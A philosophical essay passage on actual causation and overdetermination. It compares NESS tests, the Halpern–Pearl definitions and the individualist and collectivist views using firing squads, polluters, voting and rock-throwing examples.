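Suppose first that Ann belongs to a minimal sufficient set S. If we remove Ann and everyone outside S, the rest of S is not enough to produce the outcome, so the people we removed form a blocking set. If this set is larger than necessary, people can return one at a time, as long as the outcome still fails. Ann can never return, because all of S would then be present and the outcome would occur. Once nobody else can return, the people still absent form a minimal blocking set that includes Ann.

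Now suppose that Ann belongs to a minimal blocking set R. The outcome does not occur if everyone in R is absent, but because R is minimal, it does occur if Ann alone returns. Ann and the people outside R are therefore sufficient. We then remove people from this group one at a time, as long as the outcome still occurs. We can never remove Ann, because the people outside R are not sufficient without her, so we end with a minimal sufficient set that includes her.

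In the 10–1 vote, a winning group of six that includes Ann leaves out four of the candidate's supporters. Those four and Ann make up a blocking group of five. In general, with m contributors and a threshold of t, adding one member of a sufficient set of t to the m − t contributors outside it gives a blocking set of m − t + 1.

In models of this kind, freezing variables makes no difference, so the minimal blocking sets are exactly the causes under the modified definition. An event is therefore part of such a cause if and only if it is a NESS cause. The updated definition also identifies the same contributors, since it does not let an event qualify by relying on help that nobody gave. The original definition can identify more contributors, such as a man who loads a gun that nobody fires. The NESS test excludes him because every sufficient set that includes his loading also needs a shot that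 never happened.

So in these models, anyone who accepts Halpern's suggestion to call parts of causes "causes" agrees with Wright about who caused what. The remaining question is whether each of these contributors caused the outcome or was only part of a cause.

The proof fails if contributors' acts depend on one another. When the captain fires along with his obedient riflemen, and a single variable stands for his signal and his shot, the modified definition gives the riflemen no part in causing the death. Under the NESS test, each rifleman is a cause because his shot guaranteed the death, which is the more believable result. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* reports that Rosenberg and Glymour call the modified definition's verdict in their gang version of the case "morally intolerable".

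### Two polluters

Contributions of different sizes cause trouble for both approaches. In the river example from Halpern, where company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant and company B dumps 60, the verdicts depend on how much it takes to kill the fish:

| Account | 120 kg kills | 80 kg kills | 50 kg kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | A and B | A | Neither |
| Mackie | A and B | A | A and B only together |
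| NESS test | A and B | A | A and B |
| Original and updated definitions | A and B | A, and B if A could have dumped a suitable smaller amount | A and B |
| Modified definition | A and B | A | A and B only together |

If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, they would have survived had either one of the companies not polluted, so both companies are causes on every account. If it takes 50 kilograms, each company's pollution was enough on its own, as in the riflemen case, and the accounts disagree in the same way.

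When the threshold is 80 kilograms, the NESS test excludes B, just as the modified definition does. Any sufficient set that includes B's 60 kilograms must also include A's 100, which makes B's unnecessary. Under the original and updated definitions, B is a cause if A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A's only alternative was to dump nothing. Halpern is unsure which answer is right. He notes that in law, one would typically want to call B a contributing cause, and he doubts that B's status should depend on what else A could have done.

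The verdicts of the modified definition and the NESS test also depend on which alternatives the other contributors had. Dyrkolbotn shows this with Jane, who gives Bob half a deadly dose of poison, and Julie, who gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, Jane is not a cause under either account. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane is a NESS cause and part of a cause under the modified definition. Similarly, if A could only have dumped 50 kilograms or 100, B's 60 would have guaranteed the deaths at a threshold of 80, and B would count. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's causal role should depend on an option that Julie did not take.

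Excluding Jane is harder to defend when we consider the size of her dose. If she gives 99% of a deadly dose and Julie gives a whole one, Jane is not a cause under the NESS test or the modified definition, but if she gives only 1% and Julie gives 99%, she is a but-for cause. Dyrkolbotn concludes that we should understand a cause as anything that makes a causal contribution, since otherwise we would have to say how much poison is enough to count.

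We can include B by dividing the pollution into smaller units. If the model has a separate yes-or-no variable for each of the 160 kilograms, 80 of which are enough to kill the fish, it meets the conditions of the proof. Every kilogram then belongs to a minimal sufficient set and is a NESS cause. For example, 20 kilograms from A and all 60 from B would have been just enough. Under the modified definition, every kilogram is also part of a conjunctive cause of 81 kilograms. The facts about the river are the same, but we no longer treat A's 100 kilograms as a single event.

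### What do we assume about the other contributors?

The modified definition is itself a kind of NESS test, despite the different verdicts on the riflemen. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* combines six meanings of "sufficient" with two of "necessary" to get twelve definitions of cause, and proves that one of them is equivalent to the modified definition.

The disagreement comes from different meanings of "sufficient". Under the version equivalent to the modified definition, a set is sufficient if the outcome follows when everything outside the set behaves as the equations and context dictate. The second rifleman therefore still fires, and the prisoner dies whether or not the first man fires, so the first man's shot makes no difference to sufficiency. Under a stricter meaning, the outcome must follow whatever the second rifleman does. The death is then guaranteed if the first man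 fires but not if he doesn't, so his shot is a cause by itself.

Beckers prefers a definition that uses a strict form of sufficiency. It counts each rifleman as a cause, including those who obey a captain who also shoots, but like the modified definition, it doesn't count company B at 80 kilograms. His other proposal, the Counterfactual NESS definition, keeps Wright's test and adds that the event must make some difference to how the outcome came about. A rifleman's shot passes, because if he had not fired, his failure to fire would not have been a NESS cause of the death. The added condition removes some odd results of following causal chains. For example, if Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle, the plain NESS test counts her not throwing as a cause, because it let his rock hit.

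Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, reach the individualist verdict by removing information. They start with a model in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner, then erase the facts about who fired and whether the prisoner died, but keep the equation linking them. This leaves open whether he died. If we add that the first soldier fired, the equation implies that the prisoner died, and this still holds if we restore any of the erased facts. The first shot is therefore a cause, and by symmetry so is the second. We only leave open whether the other soldier fired, whereas under the original Halpern–Pearl definition we would suppose that he did not.

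The method works for the 10–1 vote too. If we keep five of the winning ballots and erase the other five along with the result, the winner is unknown. Restoring any one of the erased ballots then determines the winner. The five we keep are the same kind of set W we used in the NESS test.

Andreas and Günther have since revised their account several times. Their 2025 version still counts each overdetermining event as a cause. They present it as an alternative to both counterfactual theories and regularity theories, which, like Mackie's, rest on sufficient conditions. But in June 2026, Beckers proved in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* that the 2025 version is equivalent to one of Andreas and Günther's own regularity theories and also to a counterfactual definition.

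The counterfactual equivalence has a short proof. Suppose that, given the facts we have kept, the outcome follows if the candidate cause occurred. If it also follows if the candidate did not occur, then the kept facts alone settle it. Conversely, if those facts alone settle the outcome, it still follows when we suppose that the candidate did not occur. The outcome is therefore open exactly when it would not follow if the candidate did not occur. Beckers concludes that we cannot use intuitions about examples to favour one kind of theory here, because the definitions agree on every example.

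The later versions also restrict which facts we may erase. Roughly, we may erase an event only if its occurrence is more deviant than its absence. Breaking a moral norm counts as deviant and, by default, so does the occurrence of any event. Two soldiers' shots meet this condition. Beckers objects with a case of preemption in which a trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate if she loses her nerve. The supervisor is only doing what he should, so we may not erase his readiness, and on these versions the trainee's operation does not count as a cause of the patient's survival.

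The same restriction affects overdetermination. Suppose two doctors each have a duty to give a poisoned patient a full dose of antidote, and both do. To show that either dose was a cause, we would have to leave open whether the other was given, which the restriction forbids. So neither dose counts as a cause of the recovery, although two soldiers who each fire a fatal shot both count as causes of the death.

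## When does the voting rule or the choice of variables change who counts as a cause?

When lightning and a match would each have been enough to burn the forest, each is only part of a cause under the modified definition. But Halpern shows with an example that each becomes a cause by itself if the model also includes how the fire started.

### Recording how the fire started

The original model has variables for the lightning (L), the dropped match (MD) and the fire (FF). Halpern adds three more. With more readable names than his, the equations are:

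- LightningOnly = L ∧ ¬MD
- MatchOnly = ¬L ∧ MD
- Both = L ∧ MD
- FF = LightningOnly ∨ MatchOnly ∨ Both

Lightning struck and the arsonist dropped the match, so Both is 1 and the other two new variables are 0. We can now test the lightning under the modified definition:

1. Freeze MatchOnly at its actual value, 0.
2. Set L to 0. LightningOnly stays at 0 and Both becomes 0.
3. The arsonist still drops the match, which would make MatchOnly 1 if we had not frozen it. So FF = 0 ∨ 0 ∨ 0 = 0.

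The lightning is therefore a cause. Holding LightningOnly fixed instead makes the match a cause too, and the pair is no longer a cause because it isn't minimal.

Halpern calls this "a feature of the modified definition, not a bug". He argues that a modeller who includes these variables presumably cares about how the fire came about. Without the lightning, the forest would still have burned, but through a different mechanism. He makes the same argument for variables that describe the fire's intensity, which might be greater when both events occur.

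This is a good reason to say the lightning caused the fire to start the way it did. But the but-for test already gives that result, since Both would have been 0 without the lightning. The original question was what caused there to be a fire at all, and there would have been one anyway.

A modeller can also add just one of the variables, such as MatchOnly, and write FF = L ∨ MatchOnly. Under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions, the lightning is then a cause and the match is not part of one. These equations have the same form as those for the bottle, with MatchOnly in place of "Billy's rock hits", so overdetermination has become preemption. Halpern also defends this result, because a modeller who chooses these variables is interested only in whether the fire was due to lightning. By symmetry, adding only LightningOnly makes the match the sole cause.

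| Variables added | Lightning | Match |
|---|---|---|
| None | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| All three | Cause | Cause |
| MatchOnly | Cause | Neither |
| LightningOnly | Neither | Cause |

*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) calls the three larger models conservative extensions of the first. They give the same result as the first model for every intervention on the original variables, so no experiment with lightning, matches and forests could show which of the four is right.

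### How much is up to the modeller?

Halpern accepts that the choice of model is partly subjective. A modeller has to justify her variables by how well they capture the story, and he stands by his earlier remark with Hitchcock that building a good model is more of an art than a science.

Ned Hall thought some results of the freedom to choose variables were "plainly silly". In Halpern's version of Hall's example, Alice reports which party Betty prefers, David reports which party Edward prefers, and a tabulator records both answers. David's report has no effect on Betty's entry. If we replace Alice's report with a variable for whether Betty and Edward have the same preference, the tabulator can work out Betty's entry from that variable and David's report, so David's report becomes a cause of her entry. Halpern replies that this result would be correct if the pollsters had learned only that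 Betty and Edward agreed.

The reply works for the poll because one of the models misdescribes how the information reached the tabulator. It is harder to find a fact about the fire that one of its models gets wrong. Halpern says that adding a variable commits us to being able to intervene on it, so MatchOnly has to stand for something that could fail to happen even when there is a match and no lightning. It can't just be shorthand for that combination.

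"Billy's rock hits" meets this requirement. His rock could have missed, and the variable is 0 because the rock never struck the bottle. But the match did set the forest alight, and MatchOnly is 0 only because lightning did too. If we freeze MatchOnly at 0 and take away the lightning, we treat the match as a dud, which it wasn't. This seems a good reason to leave the variable out unless a match burning alone works by some separate process.

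### Counters and lights

Adding a vote-counting machine to the model can change what counts as a cause. Under the modified definition, though, two votes for a measure that needs only one remain a conjunctive cause when the machine adds them up.

Suppose the machine has two lights instead of a counter. The first comes on if exactly one person votes in favour, the second comes on if both do, and the measure passes if either light is on. Both people vote in favour, so only the second light is on. If we freeze the first light off and remove one vote, the second light goes off, the first cannot come on, and the measure fails. Each vote is now a cause by itself, although the lights give the same information as the counter. The result changes because we can freeze just the light that would have let the remaining vote succeed, whereas the counter is a single variable that we can only freeze as a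 whole.

Hall's H-account, which Halpern criticises using the counter, does worse. It goes from no causes to two when we replace the counter with the lights. With the counter, neither vote is a cause, because removing one changes the total, which lies on the other vote's path to the outcome. With the lights, we can keep the first light off without changing the path through the second, so both votes are causes.

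Pearl's "causal beam" definition, a forerunner of the Halpern–Pearl definitions, also fails when the model includes the counter, because it classifies each vote as neither an actual nor a contributory cause. Halpern concludes that requiring every step on the path to stay the same is too strict, and that it should be enough that the changes don't affect the final outcome.

### Can a losing vote help cause a victory?

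So far, the equations for the outcome have given the same results in every version of a case. Elections also let us change what the voters could have done, and *Actual causation and simple voting scenarios* (Livengood, 2013) examines what happens when they have another candidate to choose from. In one case, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the original and updated definitions, all of A's supporters are causes of the victory and neither of B's is, as one would expect.

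If a third candidate, C, is added and nobody votes for C, the result is 17–2–0, and B's supporters become causes of A's victory. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C instead, the result would have been 9–2–8. If one of B's supporters had also switched to C, A and C would have tied at nine votes each, and A would not have won. If that voter returned to B, A would win 9–2–8, and A would still win if some of the eight returned as well. The vote for B therefore passes the test because C was an option.

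Halpern replies that the modified definition avoids this because it doesn't let us suppose that the eight voters switched. He says that any ten of A's supporters are a cause and that B's supporters are not causes. Ten is the number A needs for a majority, but the number should be eight, since moving eight votes from A to B already makes the result 9–10. He is right about B's supporters in this election, though. For C, who is 17 votes behind, to beat A, nine of A's supporters would have to switch, or eight with help from B's. So any group that could defeat A by switching and includes one of B's supporters also contains eight of A's supporters who would have been enough by themselves.

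The reply fails if C has some support. Suppose A beats B and C 5–2–2, and a tie does not count as a win. No single voter can prevent the victory, because A still leads by at least one vote after any one switch. But if one of A's supporters and one of B's both switch to C, the result is 4–1–4, and A no longer wins. Neither switch is enough without the other, so the two original votes form a minimal conjunctive cause of A's victory, even though one of them was for B.

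There are 30 such pairs. Ten consist of two of A's supporters, and the other 20 combine one of A's supporters with one of the four people who voted for B or C. Each vote for A belongs to eight causes and each losing vote to five. If ties went to A, A would still win at 4–1–4, but losing votes would still belong to causes, because A would lose 4–0–5 if one of A's supporters and both of B's switched to C.

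This can happen even when C has little support. At 17–2–1, if seven of A's supporters and C's only supporter switch to B, A and B tie at ten. The seven switching alone would not have produced the tie, so C's supporter is part of a cause. Under the earlier definitions, adding a candidate with no votes was enough to make losing votes causes, while under the modified definition, a losing vote becomes part of a cause when that candidate gets one vote.

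Halpern could answer that no losing vote is a cause by itself. But no single vote for A is a cause by itself either, and he has suggested that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense. If votes for A count as causes on that basis, so do votes for B and C.

The NESS test gives them the same status. Four votes for A, together with the 2–2 split among the others, guarantee A's victory, because A's fifth supporter can at worst make it 4–3–2. If one of B's supporters could also switch, both could vote for C and force the tie. That vote for B is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set. This fits with how people often say that a candidate won because the opposition was divided, since each losing vote helped keep it divided.

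### Fixing the loyal voters in place

In his 2014 paper, Halpern also replies to Livengood by treating committed supporters' votes as exogenous, which makes them part of the background, so they can't be causes. He introduces the idea with Livengood's story of Jack and Jill, who both stay at home while a Republican wins their district easily. Jack would have voted Republican but knows he isn't needed. Jill would have voted Democrat but is disgusted by the process. In a simple model, both abstentions are causes of the victory under the updated definition, since either person could have voted Democrat in a close election. If the model takes their political preferences as given and varies only whether they vote, Jill's abstention is a cause and Jack's is not.

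Halpern says that similar considerations apply to the 17–2–0 vote, but fixing A's supporters does not solve the problem. If we fix nine or fewer, at least eight others can still move to C, so B's supporters remain causes. If we fix ten or more, A cannot lose, and none of the votes is a cause. The only way to exclude B's supporters while keeping some of A's as causes is to fix B's supporters too, which assumes from the start that they are not causes.

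Under the same remedy, if all eleven voters in the 11–0 vote are loyal to the winner, none of their votes is a cause. That same result made the but-for test look inadequate. Halpern finds it reasonable to leave out committed supporters, because analysts who explain a close vote in Congress talk about the swing voters, but a landslide may not have any.

He also uses fixed votes to explain why people say that Ralph Nader caused Al Gore to lose the 2000 US presidential election but not that Gore caused Nader to lose it. Enough supporters of Gore and George W. Bush would never have changed their minds. In a footnote, he separates this from the question of whether either man's decision to run was a cause. Lang (2026) takes up that question in *Causality, Harm, and Elections*. Nader received about 97,000 votes in Florida, which Bush won by 537. If Gore would have won without Nader in the race,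 Nader's candidacy was a but-for cause of Bush's victory, and we can blame the result on Nader without deciding which of his voters caused it.

### A rule that counts votes in both directions

The voting rule can also give votes unexpected roles. In a puzzle that Halpern takes from Clark Glymour and colleagues, five people on a ranch, a₁ to a₅, vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay at the campfire. If a₁ and a₂ agree, the group does what they want. If a₂, a₃, a₄ and a₅ all agree and a₁ votes differently, the group does what a₁ wants. Otherwise, the majority decides. a₁ and a₂ vote for the round-up and the other three vote for the campfire, so the group goes on the round-up.

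| Who switches | Votes of a₁ to a₅ | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | a₁ and a₂ agree | Round-up |
| a₁ | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | Majority | Campfire |
| a₂ | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | a₁ against the other four | Round-up |
| a₃ | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | a₁ and a₂ agree | Round-up |
| a₂ and a₃ | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | Majority | Campfire |

Under the original and updated definitions, all five votes are causes of the round-up. Halpern notes that under the modified definition only a₁'s vote is a cause, which is correct for single votes. But the last row of the table shows that a₂'s and a₃'s votes form a conjunctive cause, since switching both changes the result and switching either one alone does not. a₂'s vote also forms a conjunctive cause with a₄'s and with a₅'s. Every vote is therefore at least part of a cause of the round-up, including the three cast against it.

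When a₃'s vote is part of a cause, it is because a₃ would have helped to prevent the round-up by voting *for* it. Once a₂ switches, a₁ is alone against four and wins under the special rule. If a₃ then joins a₁, that rule no longer applies, and the two of them lose 3–2. This can't happen in an ordinary majority vote, where extra support never hurts.

Halpern's intuition is that a₁'s and a₂'s votes are the causes. To get this result, he adds a variable for each of the three rules, which records whether the rule applies and what it recommends. We can then hold the second rule inactive. If a₂ switches, the majority decides and the group stays at the campfire, so a₂'s vote is a cause by itself. The pairs are therefore no longer minimal, and the votes of a₃, a₄ and a₅ no longer count as causes.

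That seems right if the ranch really uses those three rules. But Halpern also gives a different description of the procedure that produces the same decision for every possible set of votes. The group goes on the round-up in either of these cases:

- a₁ votes for it, unless a₂ votes against it and exactly one of the other three votes for it.
- a₁ votes against it, while a₂ and exactly two of the other three vote for it.

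If we add variables for these two rules instead, all five votes are causes under the updated definition, and the pairs are again causes under the modified one. The verdict can reasonably depend on the extra variables here, because a group can follow one procedure and not the other, and its written rules might show which one it follows.

### An antidote to no poison

The bodyguard's unneeded antidote is a harder case to explain with the equations. Its "or" equation has the same form as the one for the fire, but most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival.

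In the 2014 paper, Halpern separates the cases by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison:

- Neutralised = ¬Refrains ∧ Antidote
- Survives = Refrains ∨ Neutralised

Neutralised is actually 0, and the antidote is no longer a cause or part of one. But we got the same equations by adding only MatchOnly to the fire, where they removed the match from the causes. A modeller could also add a contrived variable for "the assassin refrains and there is no antidote", which would make the antidote the sole cause of the survival.

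So we cannot decide which variable to add from the equations alone. We have reason to add Neutralised because it describes a chemical reaction that never took place, just as Billy's rock never hit the bottle. In the fire, by contrast, both the lightning and the match set the forest alight. Symmetric overdetermination requires every contributor's process to run to completion, but the antidote's did not, because it never had any poison to act on. The simple "or" equation does not distinguish between these cases.

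### What normality adds

The other way to separate the cases is Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of situations by normality, which excludes the antidote but keeps the match.

Halpern reports that Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer think well-chosen variables make such rankings unnecessary. He disagrees, partly because rankings help with voters like Jack and Jill. They also help with the assassin, whose restraint still counts as a cause of the survival even after we add Neutralised. Most people would deny that too, and the ranking excludes the restraint because poisoning coffee is less normal than leaving it alone.

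"Normal" can mean either usual or permitted, and Halpern and Hitchcock allow both meanings. Livengood, Sytsma and Rose argue in *Following the FAD* that theories of causation would match ordinary judgments better if they dropped typicality and considered only what people ought to do. Halpern wonders whether we would judge the antidote case differently in a world where poisoning was common. If "normal" means usual, the antidote could become part of a cause in such a world, even though this cup contained no poison.

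Normality also limits how far a modeller can change the verdict by adding variables. Halpern proves that without normality, a series of conservative extensions can make an event alternate endlessly between being a cause and not being one. He starts with two unrelated events, E and F, that both occur. He then adds a variable X, normally 1, so that F fails if E and X are both 0. Under the updated definition, E becomes a cause of F because we can suppose that X is 0. Next he adds a variable Y that copies X, and lets F fail if E occurs while X and Y differ. E is then no longer a cause, and adding another pair of variables starts the cycle again. Under the modified definition, the same series makes E alternate between being part of a cause and not being part of one.

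Halpern stops the cycle by assuming that it is abnormal for an added variable to depart from its equation. Under the updated definition, a single event that isn't a cause then cannot become one. Under the modified definition, the same assumption also undoes his treatment of the fire. To make the lightning a cause by itself, we had to hold MatchOnly at 0 when there was a match and no lightning. That breaks MatchOnly's equation and so counts as abnormal, which means the lightning and the match go back to being a conjunctive cause.

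Unfortunately, Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle's shattering for the same kind of reason. We have to suppose that she doesn't throw and that Billy, who never misses, throws and misses. In their review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour point out that he recognises that if this situation is abnormal, Suzy's throw is not a cause, and the two throws together are. He responds that it does not seem so abnormal after all, which the reviewers compare to arguing "I need it to be the case that p; therefore, p". A ranking strict enough to make the lightning only part of a cause does the same to Suzy's throw, even though hers was the only rock that hit the bottle.

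## Do overdetermining events cause the outcome one by one, or only together?

When two rocks shatter a window at the same moment, individualists hold that each throw caused the shattering, while collectivists hold that only the two together did. Schaffer, who named these views and defends individualism, thinks an individualist can also count the pair as a cause, though he doubts that this matters much, since the pair is nothing more than the two throws.

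Most philosophers who took sides before him did so without much argument. McDermott and Dowe found individualism intuitive. Mackie and, in 1986, David Lewis thought intuitions about these cases were unclear, and their theories of causation led them to collectivism. Under Lewis's 2000 theory, which considers whether altering one event would have altered another, each throw is a cause. Louis Loeb proposed in 1974 that we need both an individualist and a collectivist concept of causation, and D. H. Mellor argued for collectivism in 1995.

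The dispute also affects the philosophy of mind. Some philosophers believe that a person's mental state and her brain state are distinct, and that each is enough to produce her behaviour. If collectivism is true, neither state causes her behaviour by itself.

### Do both rocks affect how the window breaks?

Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that real overdetermination is impossible. Two rocks break a window slightly differently from one, so the exact shattering that occurred would not have happened if either rock had been missing. Each throw therefore passes the but-for test. On this view, supposed cases of overdetermination are ordinary cases of joint causation in which we have described the effect too loosely.

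Schaffer replies that this standard produces far too many causes. A bystander at a murder and a dog howling in the distance both send a little light or sound to the scene, which presumably makes a tiny difference to how the victim dies. If every such difference makes it a different death, the bystander and the dog helped to cause it. Likewise, in an 8–3 vote, every ballot is a but-for cause of the exact score, including the ballots for the loser.

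Bunzl also relies on the actual laws of nature. Suppose two wizards each cast a spell that would alone turn a prince into a frog at midnight, and the two spells together have exactly the same effect as one. We can still sensibly ask what caused the transformation, and describing the frog in more detail will not answer the question.

Jaegwon Kim accepted that overdetermination is possible but thought it would take a conspiracy or a coincidence. Schaffer answers that it happens whenever a cause has parts that would each have been enough. Each half of a large rock may be able to break a window, and the halves arrive together because they belong to the same rock. Engineers also create redundancy on purpose, for example by supporting a roof with ten columns when any five would hold it up. No column could hold up the roof alone, so the columns are more like voters than riflemen. But they can be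 divided into two groups of five that are each enough, which is impossible with the eleven voters.

### What do we use causes for?

Schaffer's own case for individualism begins with the fact that we use causes to predict, explain and control their effects, and to decide who is responsible. Each of two overdetermining throws seems to serve all these purposes. If we know that a rock is flying hard at a window, we can predict that the window will break. "Because she threw a rock at it" explains why it broke. If she had thrown harder, the window would have broken more violently, and no judge would accept her plea that she didn't do it.

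Mellor objects that prediction, explanation and control all require a cause to make its effect more likely. With the second rock already on its way, the chance of a broken window is 1, so the first rock cannot raise it. Schaffer replies with a case of preemption. A determined vandal with a weak arm throws a rock, which stops a hesitant vandal with a strong arm from throwing. The first vandal's throw may make the window less likely to break, yet if his rock breaks it, his throw is the cause. So a cause need not raise the probability of its effect.

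But as Swanson points out in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, we also want causal knowledge to tell us what would have happened otherwise. Stopping one rock would not have saved the window. Throwing it harder would have changed how the window broke but not whether it broke. Schaffer's reply to Bunzl depends on keeping these questions separate.

This argument works better for riflemen than for voters. One ballot in an 11–0 election doesn't let us predict or explain the victory. The voter may still be a cause, because half a deadly dose of poison doesn't let us predict a death either, yet everyone counts it as a cause when somebody else supplies the other half.

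Loeb thought that different uses call for different concepts of causation. Suppose a man recalls an acquaintance's name just as a friend whispers it to him. He still remembers the name, and remembering seems to require that earlier knowledge cause present knowledge. His earlier knowledge must then be a cause by itself, even though the whisper alone would have given him the name. But when two assassins each fire a fatal shot, Loeb found it unclear whether either killed the victim. He concluded that killing involves a collectivist concept of causation, while remembering involves a broader, individualist one, which he called being a C-condition.

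Schaffer accepts the memory example but not the conclusion about killing. If it is unclear whether an assassin killed the victim, individualism could still be true. And even if he didn't kill the victim, he may have caused the death, since killing may require more than causing a death. This seems right, and it leaves Loeb with a better argument for individualism than for collectivism.

Loeb's idea of using two concepts is still useful. In a later reply to a critic, he analyses C-conditions using disjunctions of events on which the outcome depends, and presents this as an extension of Lewis's theory. This is close to Halpern's distinction between a cause and part of a cause. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, goes further. He doubts that there is a single causal relation for philosophers to define, and thinks they should instead describe the many ways events can be connected.

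### Do complete processes settle the matter?

Each rock follows an unbroken path from a hand to the window. Schaffer argues that a complete process like this is almost always enough for causation. The exceptions he knows of do not resemble overdetermination. In one, someone paints a rock purple and someone else throws it. A process connects the painting to the broken window, but the rock would have taken the same path without the paint, though not without the throw.

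A collectivist can reply that effects almost always depend on their causes, and ask why processes should matter more than dependence. Schaffer answers that in cases of preemption, the effect doesn't depend on its cause. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, but her throw is the cause because her rock completed its path and Billy's did not. If looking at processes gives the right answer there, we should also rely on them when both rocks hit.

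This argument was stronger in 2003 than it is now. Schaffer allowed that someone might find a treatment of preemption that suited collectivists, but he saw none as promising as his own. Halpern's modified definition provides one. It counts Suzy's throw as a cause by itself in the preemption case, but counts two throws that hit at once as a cause only together. So we can accept that Suzy broke the bottle without becoming individualists.

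Processes are also less helpful in elections. Officials count ballots for the loser and the winner in the same way, so both have a complete path to the final tally.

### Where would the pair get its power?

Collectivists hold that neither throw caused the window to break. Schaffer asks whether, on that view, each throw caused anything. If neither did, the pair has a power that neither rock has, which is hard to believe of rocks. If each throw caused part of the shattering by contributing some of the force, it is hard to see why the throw wasn't a cause of the shattering, especially since its force alone was enough to break the window. A collectivist could say that each contribution was too small a part of the total, but we don't usually apply that standard, since we say that the last straw broke the camel's back even though it added very little to the load.

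This is a serious problem for collectivists who think that causing something means exercising a power, but less serious for those who think of causation as dependence. The second group can agree that each rock had the power to break the window, since that is why removing only one would have made no difference. Removing both would have saved the window, and this is true even if the pair has no force beyond that of the individual rocks.

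### Nine riflemen or one firing squad

Our intuitions also depend on how we describe the case. We tend to think of nine causes if we hear that nine riflemen shot a prisoner, but only one if we hear that a firing squad shot him. Schaffer argues that only individualists can explain both reactions.

We often mention one cause of an event and ignore the rest. When a firing squad shoots a prisoner, the gunpowder, the straps that hold him and the absence of a bulletproof screen all help to cause his death, but we rarely mention them. If we call the riflemen a firing squad, the squad becomes the topic, and one man's shot seems beside the point. An individualist can therefore say that each shot was a cause of the death, even when it would be odd to mention it.

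Mellor tried to explain why individualism might seem true even if it is false. Each shot was enough to kill, each would have caused the death without the others, and each guarantees that at least one person fired. We might mistake any of these facts for causation. Schaffer points out that the same facts hold for Billy's throw when Suzy's rock arrives first, yet nobody is tempted to say Billy broke the bottle.

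Halpern's suggestion that everyday causes are often parts of causes now gives collectivists a better explanation. If he is right, people call each rifleman's shot a cause because it is part of one. They don't call Billy's throw a cause, because once the model records which rock hit, his throw isn't part of any cause. This answers Schaffer's challenge by conceding that individualists are right about how the word "cause" is ordinarily used.

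### What is a collective cause?

Schaffer says that if causes are events, a collective cause could be a larger event with the two shots as its parts, and that if causes are facts, it could be the fact that at least one rifleman fired.

The second option removes the doubt about what it means for a combination of shots not to occur, because "at least one man fired" is false only if neither man fired.

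It also explains Halpern's remark that it is sometimes better to think of a conjunctive cause as a disjunction. Under the modified definition, we write the cause as A = 1 ∧ B = 1, but we test it by setting both variables to 0, as we must to make A = 1 ∨ B = 1 false.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) suggests that we could instead read a disjunctive claim as a choice between two causes. That reading fails here because neither shot is a cause under the modified definition.

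We also need to limit which disjunctions count. Halpern and Pass note that if we allowed disjunctions that include the outcome's own absence, anything would count as a cause. Disjunctions that restate the modified definition's conjunctive causes avoid this problem, because the minimality condition has already removed whatever is irrelevant.

Günther, in *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, changes the updated Halpern–Pearl definition to allow disjunctive causes. His example comes from Carolina Sartorio. A train is heading for a person tied to the rails beyond the point where two tracks rejoin. The right-hand track is broken. One person, Flipper, switches the train to the left-hand track, while another, Reconnecter, repairs the right-hand one. The train takes the left-hand track and kills the person, who would have survived only if neither had acted. Sartorio says that neither act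 caused the death, which happened because at least one of the two people acted.

Under Günther's definition, "Flipper switched the track or Reconnecter repaired it" is a cause because it meets these conditions:

- Both acts occurred.
- Without both of them, the person would have lived.
- With either act or both, the person would have died.
- We cannot add another event to the disjunction and still meet the other conditions.

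The last condition stops either act from being a cause by itself, since the other can always be added. The third condition excludes joint causation, where one act alone would not have been enough. In an 8–3 election, the definition yields the same groups of three voters as the modified definition, but joins their votes with "or" instead of "and".

Schaffer thinks disjunctive causes make the problem of collective power worse, because a disjunction should get its powers from the events in it. Sartorio sees no general reason why one of those events must be a cause whenever the disjunction is. She argues that Flipper and Reconnecter each prevented the other's act from having its effect. This is believable in the railway case, where the train never used the repaired track, but harder to believe about the riflemen, since both bullets hit the prisoner and neither prevented the other from wounding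 him. Günther's definition nevertheless treats the two cases alike, because their equations have the same form.

The disjunctive reading is also less exact when a variable has more than two values. In the river example, if 50 kilograms is enough to kill the fish, they would still have died had A dumped 99 kilograms and B 59, even though "A dumped 100 kilograms or B dumped 60" would then be false. The modified definition requires only that some alternative, such as both companies dumping nothing, would have saved the fish.

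Halpern and Pass show how permissive the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation can be. In their example, Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code, but he runs away. Under the definition, his running away caused the explosion because he could have entered the right code, even if he didn't know it.

### Could there be no fact about which event was the cause?

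Swanson proposes a third view, that it is indeterminate whether either rock caused the window to break. He says it is definitely true, though, that the window broke because somebody threw at least one of them. He wants to avoid both giving the pair a mysterious power and making each throw a cause.

Swanson introduces the idea with two sports stars. Al plays for the Angels, Betty plays for the Brewers, and another team wins the championship. If Al and Betty had been teammates, they would have played for either the Angels or the Brewers, and their team would have won, but nothing settles which team. Swanson concludes that it is indeterminate whether their playing apart caused the Angels to lose, and also whether it caused the Brewers to lose. Their playing apart definitely caused the fact that both teams lost, since one of them would otherwise have won.

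In the case of the two rocks, by contrast, we know that the second rock would have broken the window even if the first had not been thrown. Swanson gets indeterminacy in the sports example by combining Lewis's 1973 theory with Robert Stalnaker's account of counterfactuals, on which some claims about what would have happened are neither true nor false. For the rocks, the same combination implies that neither throw was a cause, and leaves nothing indeterminate.

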